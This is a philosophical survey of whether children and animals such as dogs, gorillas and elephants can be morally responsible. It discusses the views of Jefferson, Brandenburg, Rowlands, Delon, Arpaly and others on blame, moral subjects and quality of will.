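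If little Jane kicked little Jimmy, Jefferson would tell her that it was wrong, ask how she would feel if someone did it to her, and quite likely cancel her half-hour of computer games that evening. A dog could learn from losing a treat, but not from being asked how it would feel. Jefferson considers Jane blameworthy, though less so than an adult who kicked Jimmy, and thinks blaming her should involve more explanation and milder consequences. She notices that adults often act more gravely with children than they feel. Many philosophers say that children are not yet responsible but that it is right to hold them responsible, since that is how they learn. Jefferson can't accept this, because on her account being responsible and being rightly held responsible go together. She says instead that Jane is partly responsible, and that adults hold her partly responsible.

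Responsibility therefore comes in degrees, which depend on how far someone can understand moral reasons and act on them, not on how easily they can be influenced. Jefferson points out that if ease of influence were the measure, children would be more responsible than adults. A collie's ability to learn in one lesson does not make it more responsible, and a stubborn adult is not excused for having ignored a hundred lectures.

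Jefferson therefore has two measures, which could in theory conflict. Whether someone is responsible at all depends on whether blame can develop or sustain their moral agency, but how responsible they are depends on how much moral agency they already have. A person of great moral wisdom who could improve no further would not be responsible at all by the first measure, but highly responsible by the second. Jefferson doubts that such people exist. A wise person who does a wrong they could have avoided evidently still has something to learn.

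Jefferson's main example of a human who will never acquire moral understanding is the psychopath, though she regards it as unsettled whether psychopaths really are "morally colour blind". If a psychopath is, he is not morally responsible, and other people would have to manage him by warning him what they will do if he offends. They could still call him callous and his acts cruel. Philosophers call this kind of responsibility attributability, meaning that an act reflects well or badly on the person who did it. Jefferson is concerned with accountability, which means that others may demand certain conduct of someone and blame him when he falls short. She also mentions severely autistic teenagers who cannot speak, have intellectual disabilities and attack their families under stress. She says their families need ways to restrain and manage them, but that treating them as fully blameworthy would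 be both uncompassionate and mistaken.

The test therefore does not depend on being human. This is an advantage over simply stipulating that the theory applies to people, and it shows that dogs are not excluded just for being animals. A human who fails the test is in the same position as a dog only with respect to blame. Some readers will dislike this comparison, but a person who cannot be blamed can still be wronged, and others may owe him a great deal of care.

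### Brandenburg on children and adults

Brandenburg (2021), in *Consequentialism and the Responsibility of Children*, agrees that the newer accounts are meant to avoid the old objection that infants and animals would have to count as responsible. But she suspects that McGeer's and Jefferson's accounts still count too many children as responsible. Very young children help, share and comfort others even when no authority is present. Psychologists disagree about what explains this behaviour, but if it expresses some moral agency, these children may qualify as responsible.

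Jefferson could reply that she would wait for evidence from psychologists, but that reply is weaker against another of Brandenburg's arguments. A child may first follow a rule to stay out of trouble and years later follow it for moral reasons. She may also come to endorse habits that were drilled into her. If being held to norms at age one helps to make her a moral agent at age ten, why should the delay matter to a theory that defines responsible agents by what being held to norms can develop in them?

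Brandenburg's main concern, though, is how these theories would have people treat adults. They give the same reason for holding a child and an adult to a norm, so if patient explanation without grudges works best on both, adults should get it too. She thinks this overlooks that blaming another adult is also a way to find out where that person stands. Suppose a friend lied to you about having once dated your partner. When you confront him, he may see that he was wrong. He may turn out to care more about being liked than about the truth, so you are better off avoiding him, at least in some matters. Or he may sincerely think it was a harmless white lie, and the two of you may find a way to get along without ever agreeing. Any of these can be a good outcome, but only the first clearly makes him a better moral agent.

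A small child cannot take part in this. If she refuses to share a toy, she has no view about property that she could defend and accept the consequences of. Teenagers may have such views, but Brandenburg thinks adults should let them try these views out without losing relationships over them. She concludes that children and adults differ in kind, not only in degree. Adults can demand that a young child keep learning, but they should not blame her for the harm she did.

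In the case of the chops, this puts the dog even further from an adult wrongdoer. The master may discover that he can't trust the dog in the kitchen and shut the door, which is a kind of avoidance, but he has not discovered that they disagree about theft. A defender of forward-looking blame could therefore exclude dogs from the kind of blame adults receive without mentioning improvement. This would not separate the dog from Jane, because she has no settled view to stand by either. To separate them, the defender still has to claim that Jane can learn something from reproach that the dog cannot.

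### What the dog is now and what it could become

When Jefferson says that responsible agents "can in principle" understand moral reasons, she might mean that they are able to now or that they could become able to. The example of the dog doesn't show which she means, because a dog seems to meet neither condition.

The one-year-old is a better test because this child will probably become a moral agent. If potential were enough, the child would already be responsible for hitting, which Jefferson denies. Potential doesn't seem to be necessary either. Suppose a girl understands exactly as much as Jane does, but an illness has permanently stopped her moral development. If she kicked Jimmy too, it would be odd to reproach Jane and merely condition this girl on the grounds that Jane will understand more at fifteen. Jefferson's definition covers maintaining moral agency as well as developing it,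 so Jefferson could say that blame helps the girl keep the understanding she has, but this reply requires her to have some understanding already.

On the most plausible reading, responsibility depends on what an individual can already learn from. A responsible agent must be able to take a reproach as a moral reason, and so learn why the act was wrong, not only that it had unpleasant consequences for her. Jane can do this up to a point. The one-year-old cannot yet, and the dog and the person in the last case never will. On this reading, Jefferson reaches the right verdict in every row of the table. It also answers Brandenburg's question about delay. Saying "no" to a one-year-old may help to make her a moral agent by the age of ten, but so may feeding her and teaching her to talk, and none of these is blame if she cannot take it as blame.

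This reading brings Jefferson closer to Vargas than she intended, because both accounts then depend mainly on what a creature understands now. They still differ over a creature that grasps moral reasons perfectly but that reproach could never affect, though there may be no such creatures. It would lack the capacities Jefferson requires but might have the ones Vargas requires.

### Whether blame teaches children what it cannot teach dogs

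Everything so far assumes that blame teaches moral reasons to those who can learn them. Jefferson (2026), in *Working out how blame works*, a talk to the Aristotelian Society, treats this as not yet established. Philosophers have proposed various functions for blame, such as bringing people to agree on moral norms, but she argues that none of these proposals is developed enough to justify blame by its effects. In her draft of the talk, she accepts that if angry blame does more harm than good, people should give it up as far as their psychology allows and find another way to hold each other to account.

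Her draft mentions some unwelcome evidence about children. The philosophers David Brink and Dana Nelkin cite research that purports to show that blaming children makes them less likely to adopt a norm as their own and more likely to follow it only for reward or to avoid punishment. Kristoffer Moody and Makan Nojoumian defended a similar conclusion at length in 2025. If they are right, Jane may learn much the same thing from an adult's anger as the dog does, which is to be careful around angry adults. Jane, unlike the dog, could still learn from being asked how she would feel. But then the explanation would teach her the moral reason, while the anger and the lost computer games would only condition her. This would be a problem for a theory of blame, though perhaps not for a theory of how to bring up children.

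*A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* raises a related doubt about adults, asking whether those who are susceptible to other people's reactions will end up doing the right things for the wrong reasons. A man who keeps promises only because he dreads his friends' resentment behaves well, but in a sense his friends have trained him. The paper credits McGeer with a sophisticated answer but concludes that she has redefined sensitivity to moral reasons to suit the way people already hold each other responsible. Her requirement that agents experience blame as moral address is meant to rule out mere dread, but it does so only if they respond to what the blame is about and not just to the blamer's displeasure.

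According to Jefferson's draft, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz holds that blame improves a person only if he sees it as morally justified. Training dogs plainly seems different, since a swat can keep a puppy off the meat whether or not the puppy thinks it fair. Queloz infers that blame's good effects cannot be what justifies it, because people who thought they were being blamed merely to improve them would not accept it. Jefferson rejects the inference. Forward-looking accounts already treat blame as a response to wrongdoing, and she sees no reason why anyone should object if the person blaming him wants him to behave better. Even if she is right, Queloz's premise still distinguishes blaming people from training dogs.

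### What dogs can grasp

The case for excluding the dog rests on the factual claim that no dog can take a reproach as a moral reason. Jefferson puts this claim in terms of what people expect of dogs and offers no evidence about dogs themselves, but expectations are not enough to show that dogs are not responsible. McGeer mentions the sixteenth-century trial of the rats of Autun, in France, for stealing grain. Their lawyer, Barthélemy Chassenée, won a judgement in their favour without questioning whether rats were a proper target for a criminal complaint. If custom alone settled who is responsible, those rats would have been responsible. They were not, and that must be because of what rats are like, and the same goes for dogs.

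The claim is plausible. Many owners reproach their dogs as if they understood, so in a way people test it every day. Children who are reproached like this start within a few years to make excuses, complain that a punishment is unfair and tell off their siblings. Dogs are reproached all their lives, and the experiments on guilty looks suggest that they respond mostly to their owners' anger. Still, adults judge whether a child has understood largely by what she says, and dogs cannot speak. The experiments on forbidden food also have not shown whether a dog would object if another dog broke the rule.

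Jefferson treats responsibility as a matter of degree, so it might not take much for her account to include dogs. Suppose a dog stops biting when its playmate yelps, and does so because it dimly understands that the other dog's pain is a reason to stop. If a reproach could improve that understanding, the dog would be slightly responsible on her account, as a child much younger than Jane might be. This wouldn't make it responsible for stealing the chops, since an animal might understand pain without understanding property.

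Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, also rejects a single threshold and argues that moral agency comes in degrees and has several aspects. But she uses "moral agency" in a sense that can be separated from moral responsibility. On a view like hers, the dog could have some of what makes Jane a moral agent without being at all to blame when it bites too hard.

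## Rowlands's case that animals can be moral without being responsible

Mark Rowlands would call a dog a moral subject if it stopped biting because it minded its playmate's pain. In *Can animals be moral?* (2012), he argues that such animals may well exist, but that they would still not be responsible for what they do. He often returns to surveillance footage from a six-lane highway in Santiago, Chile, where a car has hit a dog and left it unconscious in the road. Its companion weaves through the traffic and drags it to the side. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Can Animals Be Moral?*, a podcast episode about the book, Rowlands remarks that the companion curiously used its paws and not its mouth.

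Rowlands does not claim to know what moved this dog. He leaves such questions to people who study animal behaviour, so much so that Pierce, in *Can Animals Be Moral?*, a review, found animals oddly absent from the book. He wants to show that nothing in the idea of a moral motive stops a dog from having one, which most philosophers deny. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, reconstructs the argument in seven steps, which come down to these:

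1. A being is a moral subject if moral considerations sometimes move it to act.
2. Some emotions are morally laden, meaning that they are correct only if some moral claim is true.
3. When a being acts on a morally laden emotion, a moral consideration moves it.
4. Some animals have morally laden emotions and sometimes act on them.
5. So some animals are moral subjects.

The first premise is a definition, and the fourth is partly a question for ethologists. In a piece for the Institute of Art and Ideas website, Rowlands mentions a rhesus monkey that refused food for twelve days, and nearly starved, because taking it would have given another monkey an electric shock. Solomon's puppies would starve too, but out of fear for themselves. The monkey may have cared about the other monkey, or it may just have found the other's distress unpleasant to be near, in which case moving the other monkey out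 of sight and earshot would have suited it equally well. The second explanation fits the dog on the highway less easily, because the dog could have escaped an upsetting sight by leaving but ran into the traffic instead.

### When an emotion is correct

The second premise depends on how emotions can go wrong. Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, a lecture that summarises the book, gives the example of Smith, who is indignant because he thinks Jones snubbed him. If she didn't, his indignation is mistaken because he has the facts wrong. If she did snub him, but he had been insufferable when they last met and deserved it, his indignation is misguided, because it presupposes that she wronged him and she didn't. So it can avoid being misguided only if the claim "Jones was wrong to snub me" is true. In Rowlands's terms, the indignation tracks that claim, and because the claim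 is moral, the indignation is morally laden.

Suppose the dog on the highway felt distress at the sight of its companion. The distress would be mistaken if the companion were unhurt, and misguided if there were nothing bad about a dog lying injured in traffic. So it is correct only if something like "it is bad that this dog is hurt" is true. The dog cannot think that thought, and Rowlands does not need it to. Human observers use the sentence to say what would make the dog's distress correct. The dog does need something like a belief about the facts, such as that its companion is lying there and not moving, but its distress is enough to supply the evaluation.

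Taken literally, Rowlands's definition of a morally laden emotion is too broad, because it requires only that some moral claim be true whenever the emotion is not misguided. "Torture for fun is wrong" is presumably true whatever any dog feels, so even a dog's fear of the vacuum cleaner would meet this condition. Rowlands must mean that the truth of the claim makes the emotion fitting, and he comes close to saying so in the lecture. On that reading, fear of the vacuum cleaner is not morally laden. Neither are the feelings of Campbell's dog, since hunger for chops and fear of a swat can both be fitting even if no one has done right or wrong.

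Rowlands's list of morally laden emotions includes jealousy, malice and resentment as well as compassion and tolerance, so bad motives could be enough to make an animal a moral subject.

### Motives without responsibility

Rowlands thinks philosophers have conflated what motivates someone to act with whether he can be judged for it. He imagines that his wife, tired of a dirty house, secretly hypnotises him so that he feels an irresistible desire to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". The desire motivates him, but he deserves no praise for mopping. Hard determinism holds that nobody is responsible for what they do, because every action has prior causes. If it were true, people would still have motives, but nobody would deserve praise or blame.

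Mopping is not a moral matter, so a critic can grant all this and still say that moral motives are different. Two cases bear on this objection. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys, Jon Venables and Robert Thompson, abducted and killed two-year-old James Bulger near Liverpool. Rowlands asks his readers to suppose, as many theories of moral development suggest, that the boys were too young to be morally responsible. That would not make their motives morally neutral, as hunger is. Similarly, if hard determinism turned out to be true, nobody could rightly blame Hitler, but his hatred of Jews would be just as evil.

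These cases make it hard to insist that only responsible beings have good or evil motives, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that a dog can have them. The boys presumably knew something about right and wrong, which on a view like Jefferson's would make them partly responsible. Hitler could think about his motives as well as anyone, and determinism would remove only his ability to choose otherwise. A dog presumably can't think about its motives at all, which is the usual reason for denying that it can be moral. So Rowlands needs an example of someone who does good and never reflects.

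### Myshkin and Marlow

Rowlands calls this person Myshkin, after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, and uses him as a stand-in for an animal. Myshkin hates to see suffering and is glad when other people are happy, and he helps them because of these feelings. He cannot ask himself whether a feeling is the right one to have, or whether what he is about to do is right. Rowlands builds him up in stages.

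Rowlands at first says only that Myshkin's feelings and acts seem good, because anyone who denies that Myshkin is a moral subject will also deny that he is really kind. Rowlands then introduces Marlow, a character named after Joseph Conrad's narrator. Marlow scrutinises every motive and almost always reaches the right moral conclusion. He considers Myshkin's situations independently and concludes that one ought to feel what Myshkin feels and do what he does. So Myshkin's feelings and acts are in fact good, and there are moral reasons for them, even though Myshkin could never state one.

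Rowlands calls these external reasons, meaning reasons that do not depend on the person's own motives. He admits that the philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced the term, denied that there are any. Rowlands may not need them here, because Williams allowed that people have reason to do what serves their motives, and helping others serves Myshkin's.

A critic may object that Myshkin gets things right only by luck. So Rowlands gives him an unconscious "moral module" that arrives at the right response as reliably as Marlow does. Myshkin's reasons are now somewhere in his head, and he differs from Marlow only in being unaware of them.

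Rowlands compares Myshkin's case with blindsight. People with certain injuries to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess better than chance where an object is. Rowlands imagines someone with super-blindsight, who says he sees nothing anywhere but dodges obstacles and catches a baseball, explaining each time that he just had a feeling something was there. The man is using his eyes and visual cortex, so Rowlands finds it more plausible that he sees in an unusual way than that he doesn't see, and thinks that Myshkin is likewise moral in an unusual way. The comparison shows that someone can be sensitive to a thing without knowing how. It is a weaker reply to a critic who thinks that acting morally takes more than sensitivity, because hardly anyone believes that seeing takes more than that.

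For Rowlands, what Myshkin has is enough to make someone a minimal moral subject. Such a being is sensitive to the features that make situations good or bad, and this sensitivity comes from a reliable mechanism and can be assessed as correct or incorrect. The dog on the highway would qualify if it would not have felt that distress with its companion trotting safely beside it, if Marlow would endorse the distress, and if the distress came from a settled disposition. One video isn't enough to establish that the dog has such a disposition.

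On Rowlands's definition, as Delon reports it, someone is a moral agent to the extent that she understands what she is doing, its likely consequences, and how to evaluate them. Marlow has a great deal of this understanding and Myshkin has little. Rowlands holds that every moral agent is also a moral subject, but that a moral subject need not be an agent.

### From scrutiny to control

Someone might still complain that Myshkin has no control over what he feels or does. His motives push him about like a cork on the sea, in an image that Rowlands uses for the view he rejects. The complaint starts from Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can":

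1. A moral motive is one that its owner ought to act on or ought to resist.
2. Nobody ought to do what he cannot do, so he must have control over the motive.
3. He has control over it only if he can scrutinise it and ask whether to act on it.
4. Animals cannot scrutinise their motives.
5. So animals have no moral motives.

Rowlands finds versions of this in Kant and Aristotle. According to the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, an animal acting on instinct is aware of what it fears, but a rational animal is also aware that it is afraid, so it can ask whether it should act on its fear. Aristotle required a virtuous person to know that her act is virtuous and to choose it for that reason.

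Rowlands attacks the third step by asking how scrutiny could provide control. The experience of deliberating doesn't provide it, because a hard determinist can grant that people feel free. Thinking about one's motives doesn't provide it either. Suppose Marlow is at the roadside, where pity draws him towards the traffic and fear holds him back. He asks himself which to act on and settles on pity. Something led him to that answer, perhaps his upbringing or his mood. Situationist psychologists think that people's moral judgements shift with circumstances they barely notice, so as a guard at Abu Ghraib Marlow might approve of motives he would reject at home.

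Rowlands admits that the strong version of situationism is probably unrealistic, but his main point does not depend on it. If Myshkin is at the mercy of his motives, then Marlow is at the mercy of whatever makes him evaluate his motives as he does. Marlow could evaluate those evaluations, but something would determine how he did that too, and so on without end. Rowlands calls the belief that control appears at the second level the "miracle-of-the-meta". Watson had a similar doubt about Frankfurt's second-order volitions.

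The regress shows only that scrutiny is not sufficient for control, whereas the third step is that scrutiny is necessary for it. Rowlands recognizes this gap, but replies that if scrutiny is the wrong kind of thing to produce control, there is little reason to suppose that control requires it. Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, accepts the regress but thinks Rowlands concedes too much, because he never questions the assumption that a being unaware of its motives has no control over them. She believes that free agents can cause their acts without anything necessitating those acts, and that they often select among their motives unconsciously, as people do when they choose their exact path home. On her view, the dog on the highway could have given up sooner, so it has something close to the contra-causal freedom that Campbell reserved for human beings.

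A simpler reply is that a man who can ask himself whether to eat the chop can sometimes stop himself, and to that extent has more control than a man who can't. The regress doesn't rule out this ordinary control, since he can have it even if nothing further controls it. But dogs seem to have some of it too. Hooley, in *Moral Animals?*, points out that Rowlands credits his own dog, Hugo, with holding back desires that conflict with concern for others. So if control must itself be controlled at every level, people lack it as well, and if ordinary restraint is enough, Hugo has some. A defender of the traditional view could insist that only restraint guided by moral judgement counts, but would need a new argument for that, since "ought implies can" requires only that the animal be able to resist.

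Unlike Myshkin, Marlow can also explain himself. Some philosophers, following Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars, hold that only those who take part in the practice of giving reasons have reasons. Rowlands thinks this is circular. A practice is made up of actions, the intention behind an action determines which action it is, and an intention already has content, so content cannot come from the practice. But according to another review, Wisnewski's *Can Animals be Moral?* (2014), Rowlands's book ends by suggesting that the standards for moral motives may come from practices that social animals can share, in which they learn by example how to respond to distress.

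### Respect in place of praise

Rowlands thinks that understanding, rather than control, makes people responsible. People don't think they should blame someone who didn't know what she was doing, and he thinks animals understand too little of what they do to deserve blame. In the IAI interview *Animal Morality*, he dismisses the medieval practice of putting animals on trial as silly.

Rowlands's view also rules out praising animals, even the Chilean dog on the highway. He offers moral respect instead. He used to run with a wolf, or possibly a wolf-dog mix, that seemed to float along the ground, and he told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that he felt it was good that the world contained a creature that could move like that. He thinks it is good in a similar way that the world contains an animal that would do what the Chilean dog did. It is less clear what the corresponding response to a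 malicious animal would be.

Several critics doubt that responsibility can depend so heavily on understanding. Wisnewski observes that people hold one another responsible for things they neither understood nor intended, and he asks why understanding an act should make someone responsible for it if she was not already. Hooley imagines an addict who understands exactly what she is doing, what will come of it and how to evaluate it, but has little power to stop. Schrynemakers applies the regress to Rowlands's own account of people, asking why Marlow is responsible for acting on his motives if he cannot help how he assesses them. Marlow's understanding may only make him better informed about his motives, without giving him control over them.

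Understanding also comes in degrees, so agency does too, and Rowlands accepts this. Wisnewski quotes him as saying that the distinction between a mere moral subject and a moral agent may be "one of degree rather than kind". In the podcast, Rowlands says that the more a creature understands of what a situation requires, the more it can deserve praise or blame, and that animals in fact cluster towards one end of the spectrum.

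This sits awkwardly with his flat denial that animals are responsible. His explanation is that their agency is so slight that anyone forced to answer yes or no would say no. That is fair as far as it goes, since someone who knows six words of Finnish does not speak Finnish. But nobody is forcing the choice, and on a sliding scale a dog that bit out of malice would deserve some tiny amount of blame. Hooley takes Rowlands to require a threshold level of understanding before anyone is responsible. This would avoid the tiny amount of blame, but Rowlands would then have to explain why the threshold lies above every dog and below most people. (Delon doubts that any such line will hold once animals act for moral reasons.)

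### A harder case than the stolen chops

Jefferson could set Campbell's dog aside because a swat does not make it more sensitive to moral reasons. That reply is harder to use against a moral subject, which is already sensitive to them. If correction could make it more sensitive, the improvement would be much like the kind that the newer forward-looking accounts focus on.

Imagine a young dog that is mildly upset when a playmate yelps, but often too excited to stop biting. Its owner says "No!" each time. At first it stops because of her voice, and in the pause it notices the other dog. After some months it stops at the yelp, even when she is out, because the other dog's pain now bothers it more. In Rowlands's terms, its distress now tracks the badness of the pain more reliably. It still doesn't understand why biting is wrong, so he would say that it is not responsible. A theory that holds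 someone responsible whenever reproach improves their moral motives would wrongly count this dog as responsible.

Nobody has shown that scolding has this effect on dogs. A simpler explanation of the same behaviour is that the yelp has become a signal of a scolding. A similar doubt applies to Hooley's example of Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois. In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell into her enclosure and lay unconscious. She cradled him, growled at other gorillas that came near, and carried him to the staff at the gate. But the zoo had used stuffed toys to train her in mothering, and she may have been repeating what she was taught.

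The training does not settle the question by itself, because children also learn compassion partly from adults who correct them. The answer depends on what Binti Jua learned from it. If she would have guarded a limp toy as fiercely and carried it to the gate as gently, knowing it was a toy, then her behaviour was not a response to the danger the boy was in.

A counterexample only has to be possible, though, so Myshkin can replace the dog if the dog example fails. Suppose that his moral module has a flaw and he feels nothing for people with foreign accents. His friends reproach him whenever he ignores one. He never understands their point, but their reproaches gradually correct the module, and he becomes as kind to foreigners as to everyone else. Blame has improved his moral motives without increasing his moral understanding.

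Jefferson has an answer, because she wants blame to teach people why an act was wrong, and neither Myshkin nor the young dog learns that. But then her idea of being sensitive to moral reasons has to include understanding them. This means she counts almost exactly the same beings as responsible as Rowlands does, and he reaches that result without mentioning what blame achieves. Vargas has more difficulty, because Myshkin has the capacities Vargas requires if we interpret those requirements undemandingly.

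A defender of forward-looking blame could also say that Myshkin and the young dog are slightly responsible, which is easier to believe of them than of Campbell's dog. Campbell could expect nearly everyone to agree that a dog is not to blame for stealing chops, but there is no common opinion about moral subjects, and it seems natural to thank Myshkin for his help. So the trainable moral subject is a problem for theories for which Campbell's dog is not, but only if readers already agree with Rowlands that a moral subject need not be responsible.

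### Responding to a reason and acting for it

All of this assumes that moral subjects act for moral reasons. In the 2014 master's thesis *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Ring argues that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons but don't act for them. A smoke alarm, for example, responds to smoke, which is a good reason to warn people, but it doesn't sound for that reason. Ring thinks an animal can act for a moral reason only if the animal itself can track that reason, but in Rowlands's account the dog's distress tracks a moral claim that the dog is unaware of.

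The philosopher Tom Sorell makes a related complaint in IAI's *Sorell vs Rowlands*. He says that moral behaviour must be intelligible through a special kind of reason, and that it would be a joke to call a clam heroic. Rowlands agrees that these reasons must produce the behaviour, but replies that some animals meet this condition.

The dog on the highway looks more like a person than like a smoke alarm. If Rowlands is right about what it felt, it wanted its companion out of the road, and its companion's plight explains why it ran into the traffic and pulled towards the side. In that case, it acted for a reason that Marlow would call moral. Ring can reply that the dog did not act on it as a moral reason, but people in emergencies often don't either. Rowlands gives the example of a baby in a burning building. A rescuer who paused to ask whether she should embrace her urge to help would be a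 worse person for it.

Ring could say that the rescuer would recognise the reason afterwards, if asked. It is hard to see how an unused ability could change what moved her, unless it was working as a silent check. Perhaps she would have hesitated if she had noticed that saving this baby meant leaving three others, and there is no sign that the dog would have. This seems to be the best case for Ring's distinction, though the difference between the rescuer and the dog then depends on what each would have done in situations neither faced.

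If Ring is right, scolding never makes the young dog better at acting for moral reasons. It only makes the dog's responses more accurate, as a technician might do for the smoke alarm, so Jefferson can still exclude dogs. But Ring does not want to exclude animals in general. She thinks Rowlands confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal only some humans can aspire to. She also thinks some animals are responsible for what they do because they have their own social practices about sharing resources and harming others.

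## Whether an animal that acts for moral reasons can escape responsibility

Rowlands holds that some animals act for moral reasons but that none is responsible for doing so. Delon argues that it is hard to keep both claims. On one prominent theory, anyone who acts out of concern for what in fact makes an act right is responsible for it, so Rowlands's moral subjects would be responsible. If responsibility takes more than such concern, a critic can ask why acting for moral reasons doesn't take more too, and then calling a dog moral may not mean much. Delon calls accepting that some animals are responsible the liberal horn of the dilemma. The conservative horn is to deny that any are and settle for a thinner idea of a moral subject. Ring's distinction between responding to a reason and acting for it leads to this thinner idea.

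### Huckleberry Finn's good will

The theory develops Strawson's remarks about quality of will, and Nomy Arpaly gave an influential version of it in *Unprincipled Virtue*. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he is doing wrong, because he accepts the law and the rights of Jim's owner. He agonises over it, but he helps because Jim is his friend and a person, not because of his deliberation. Those facts about Jim make helping right, so Huck deserves praise even though he would not claim any. Philosophers call his concern for morality *de re*, because he cares about the things that in fact matter morally. Concern *de dicto* would be a wish to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

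Applied to Rowlands's moral subjects, the theory gives a short argument:

1. A being is responsible for an act that expresses its good will, ill will or indifference.
2. Acting from concern for what in fact makes an act right expresses good will, even in someone who has no idea that the act is right.
3. Moral subjects sometimes act from such concern.
4. So moral subjects are sometimes responsible for what they do.

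Rowlands would presumably reject the first step, since he thinks responsibility depends on understanding. Huck is an awkward case for him, because Huck misjudges his own act and still seems to deserve credit for it. Rowlands could answer that Huck, unlike a dog, can evaluate what he does, even if he does it badly here. But he would then have to explain why Huck's credit depends on an ability that nearly led him to betray Jim.

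Delon concedes that his dilemma depends on this theory of responsibility, which not everyone accepts. Zoë Johnson King thinks that Huck does the right thing by accident, because he doesn't see how his reasons for helping Jim make helping him right. If she is correct, animals can't act morally. Rowlands can't use her objection, since it would also rule out his moral subjects.

Rowlands uses the boys who killed James Bulger to argue that motives can be evil even when nobody is responsible. Delon asks why the boys' motives, if they were evil, did not make them at least somewhat responsible, and points out that a court convicted them. He adds that adults have a special reason to judge children's motives before the children are fully responsible, because this helps them become members of the moral community. That reason doesn't apply to dogs, so a reader can agree with Rowlands about the boys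 without agreeing with him about animals.

### Why Arpaly leaves dogs out

Arpaly thinks dogs aren't responsible because, although they may act for reasons and sometimes come close to acting for moral ones, they never quite do. Her argument doesn't rest on their inability to reflect on their motives, since she doesn't require that of anyone. Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, quotes her example of a child whose dog has destroyed her favourite toy dinosaur. The child's parents might explain that the dog doesn't understand "mine", "favourite" or "dinosaur". Arpaly thinks a dog is just as unable to grasp respect for persons, increasing utility or even friendship, and that it can't track them as unsophisticated people can.

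Tracking is the important part, because Huck has no theory of respect for persons either and is simply sensitive to the fact that Jim is a person. If Rowlands is right, a dog's distress can be similarly sensitive to another dog's pain, and Arpaly doesn't list pain among the things dogs can't grasp. Her argument is much stronger for property, because to wrong its master by taking the chops, Campbell's dog would need some grasp of "mine", or at least of what the loss meant to its master.

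Nailer agrees that dogs probably lack most of these concepts, but he thinks the most basic kind of moral agency requires only desires about what others feel or think. A bird that wants to feed its chicks doesn't meet this condition unless it also wants them not to be hungry. He thinks children meet it at about eighteen months, and that an elephant that tried to help a dying relative stand and the gorilla Binti Jua may meet it too. But he doubts that a golden retriever that risked her life to save a boy from a cougar met it. Nailer therefore accepts the liberal horn for a few species but leaves dogs out. Whether he is right about dogs depends on how much they understand of other minds, and the experiments with people unwilling or unable to feed them didn't settle that.

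### Grace the elephant and violent animals

Ferrin (2019), in *Nonhuman Animals Are Morally Responsible*, goes further than Nailer. According to Delon, she argues that empathy is enough for moral action and that apes, whales and elephants have it to various degrees. She draws on the primatologist Frans de Waal, who compares empathy to a Russian doll. At the core an animal catches another's emotion, in the next layer it feels concern, and in the outer layer it takes the other's perspective and gives the help the other needs. Jennifer Lynn Burgis argued in a 2018 dissertation that some animals meet Arpaly's own standard.

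Delon's example is Grace, an elephant that tried to help Eleanor, the dying matriarch of another family. According to a Prindle Institute podcast, Grace used her head to push Eleanor back onto her feet, but Eleanor eventually fell again. Grace stayed with her until dark. The next day she came back with Maui, an elephant from a third family. Both shrieked in distress as they tried to lift Eleanor, who died soon afterwards.

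Elephants take a special interest in dying and dead elephants, so curiosity might explain why Grace came back, but it doesn't explain why she lifted Eleanor. If she did it because Eleanor was in distress, she acted for what was in fact a good reason. She would then deserve credit by the standard Arpaly applies to Huck, though Arpaly would not apply it to an elephant.

The same standard ought to make some animals blameworthy. Orcas torment baby seals, and chimpanzees sometimes brutally kill infant chimpanzees. Simoneau-Gilbert describes attacks between groups of chimpanzees that left victims in agony for days. The primatologist Jane Goodall called these attacks cruel. Hunger usually excuses a predator, but Simoneau-Gilbert cites the philosopher Susana Monsó's list of signs that an animal is hunting for more than food: intense enjoyment, painful methods that prolong the prey's distress, a choice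 among several ways of killing, and play with the prey.

These signs are not conclusive. An orca may enjoy tossing a seal as a kitten enjoys a ball of wool, without noticing what the seal feels. To be cruel, it would have to be aware of the seal's suffering and enjoy it. But Ferrin relies on the same awareness of what others feel when she credits elephants with kindness. So anyone who holds animals responsible for kindness on this basis must allow that some could be responsible for cruelty. Delon finds it odd that writers on animal morality so rarely consider this.

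He also thinks mistakes here could harm the animals. Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that people grant less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, regardless of how intelligent or sentient the animals are. Farmers already consider coyotes and wolves a nuisance, and might treat them worse if they thought them wicked. This risk is a good reason to be careful about calling animals wicked, but it isn't evidence that no animals are.

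### Praise without blame, and responsibility in small amounts

Burgis thinks that animals can be praiseworthy but not blameworthy. Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin defend a similar asymmetry for people. A woman who saves a drowning child deserves no less praise because she could not have brought herself to leave, but it seems unfair to blame someone for what she could not avoid. On this view, if animals can't act otherwise, Grace can still deserve praise even though the orcas don't deserve blame.

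This does not help Rowlands, who denies that moral evaluation depends on control and does not want to praise animals anyway. It may not help Burgis either. A dog that waits at the kerb when it would rather run can do otherwise in the ordinary sense, and anyone who demands more than that will have to explain why most people have it. Delon mentions another argument for the asymmetry: mistaken blame tends to do harm and mistaken praise does not, so people should be charitable about an animal's motives, which are hard to know. He replies that this argument is about how people should treat animals and has no bearing on whether an animal is blameworthy.

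Another reply is that responsibility comes in degrees, as Jefferson says of children, and that an animal has too little of it to matter. Delon doubts that people could keep their reactions so small, since they already blame children and addicts more than they should, but this shows only that people overreact. A more serious problem is that credit, on the quality-of-will theory, depends on how much someone cares, and Grace seems to have cared a lot. Anyone who gives her only a little credit must either doubt that she cared so much or agree with Rowlands that responsibility requires understanding.

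People's overreactions might be worth tolerating if animals benefited from being held responsible. The philosopher Hanna Pickard recommends holding people with addictions responsible without blaming them, for their own sake. Delon objects that animals don't benefit as people in recovery do. An addict who is told that she can choose differently may come to believe it and act on it, much as McGeer says of people who hear "You could have done otherwise." A dog can't be encouraged in this way. It may well benefit from correction, because a dog that stops biting is more likely to keep its home. But its owner can train it not to bite without regarding it as responsible.

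### Judging a dog's character without making demands on it

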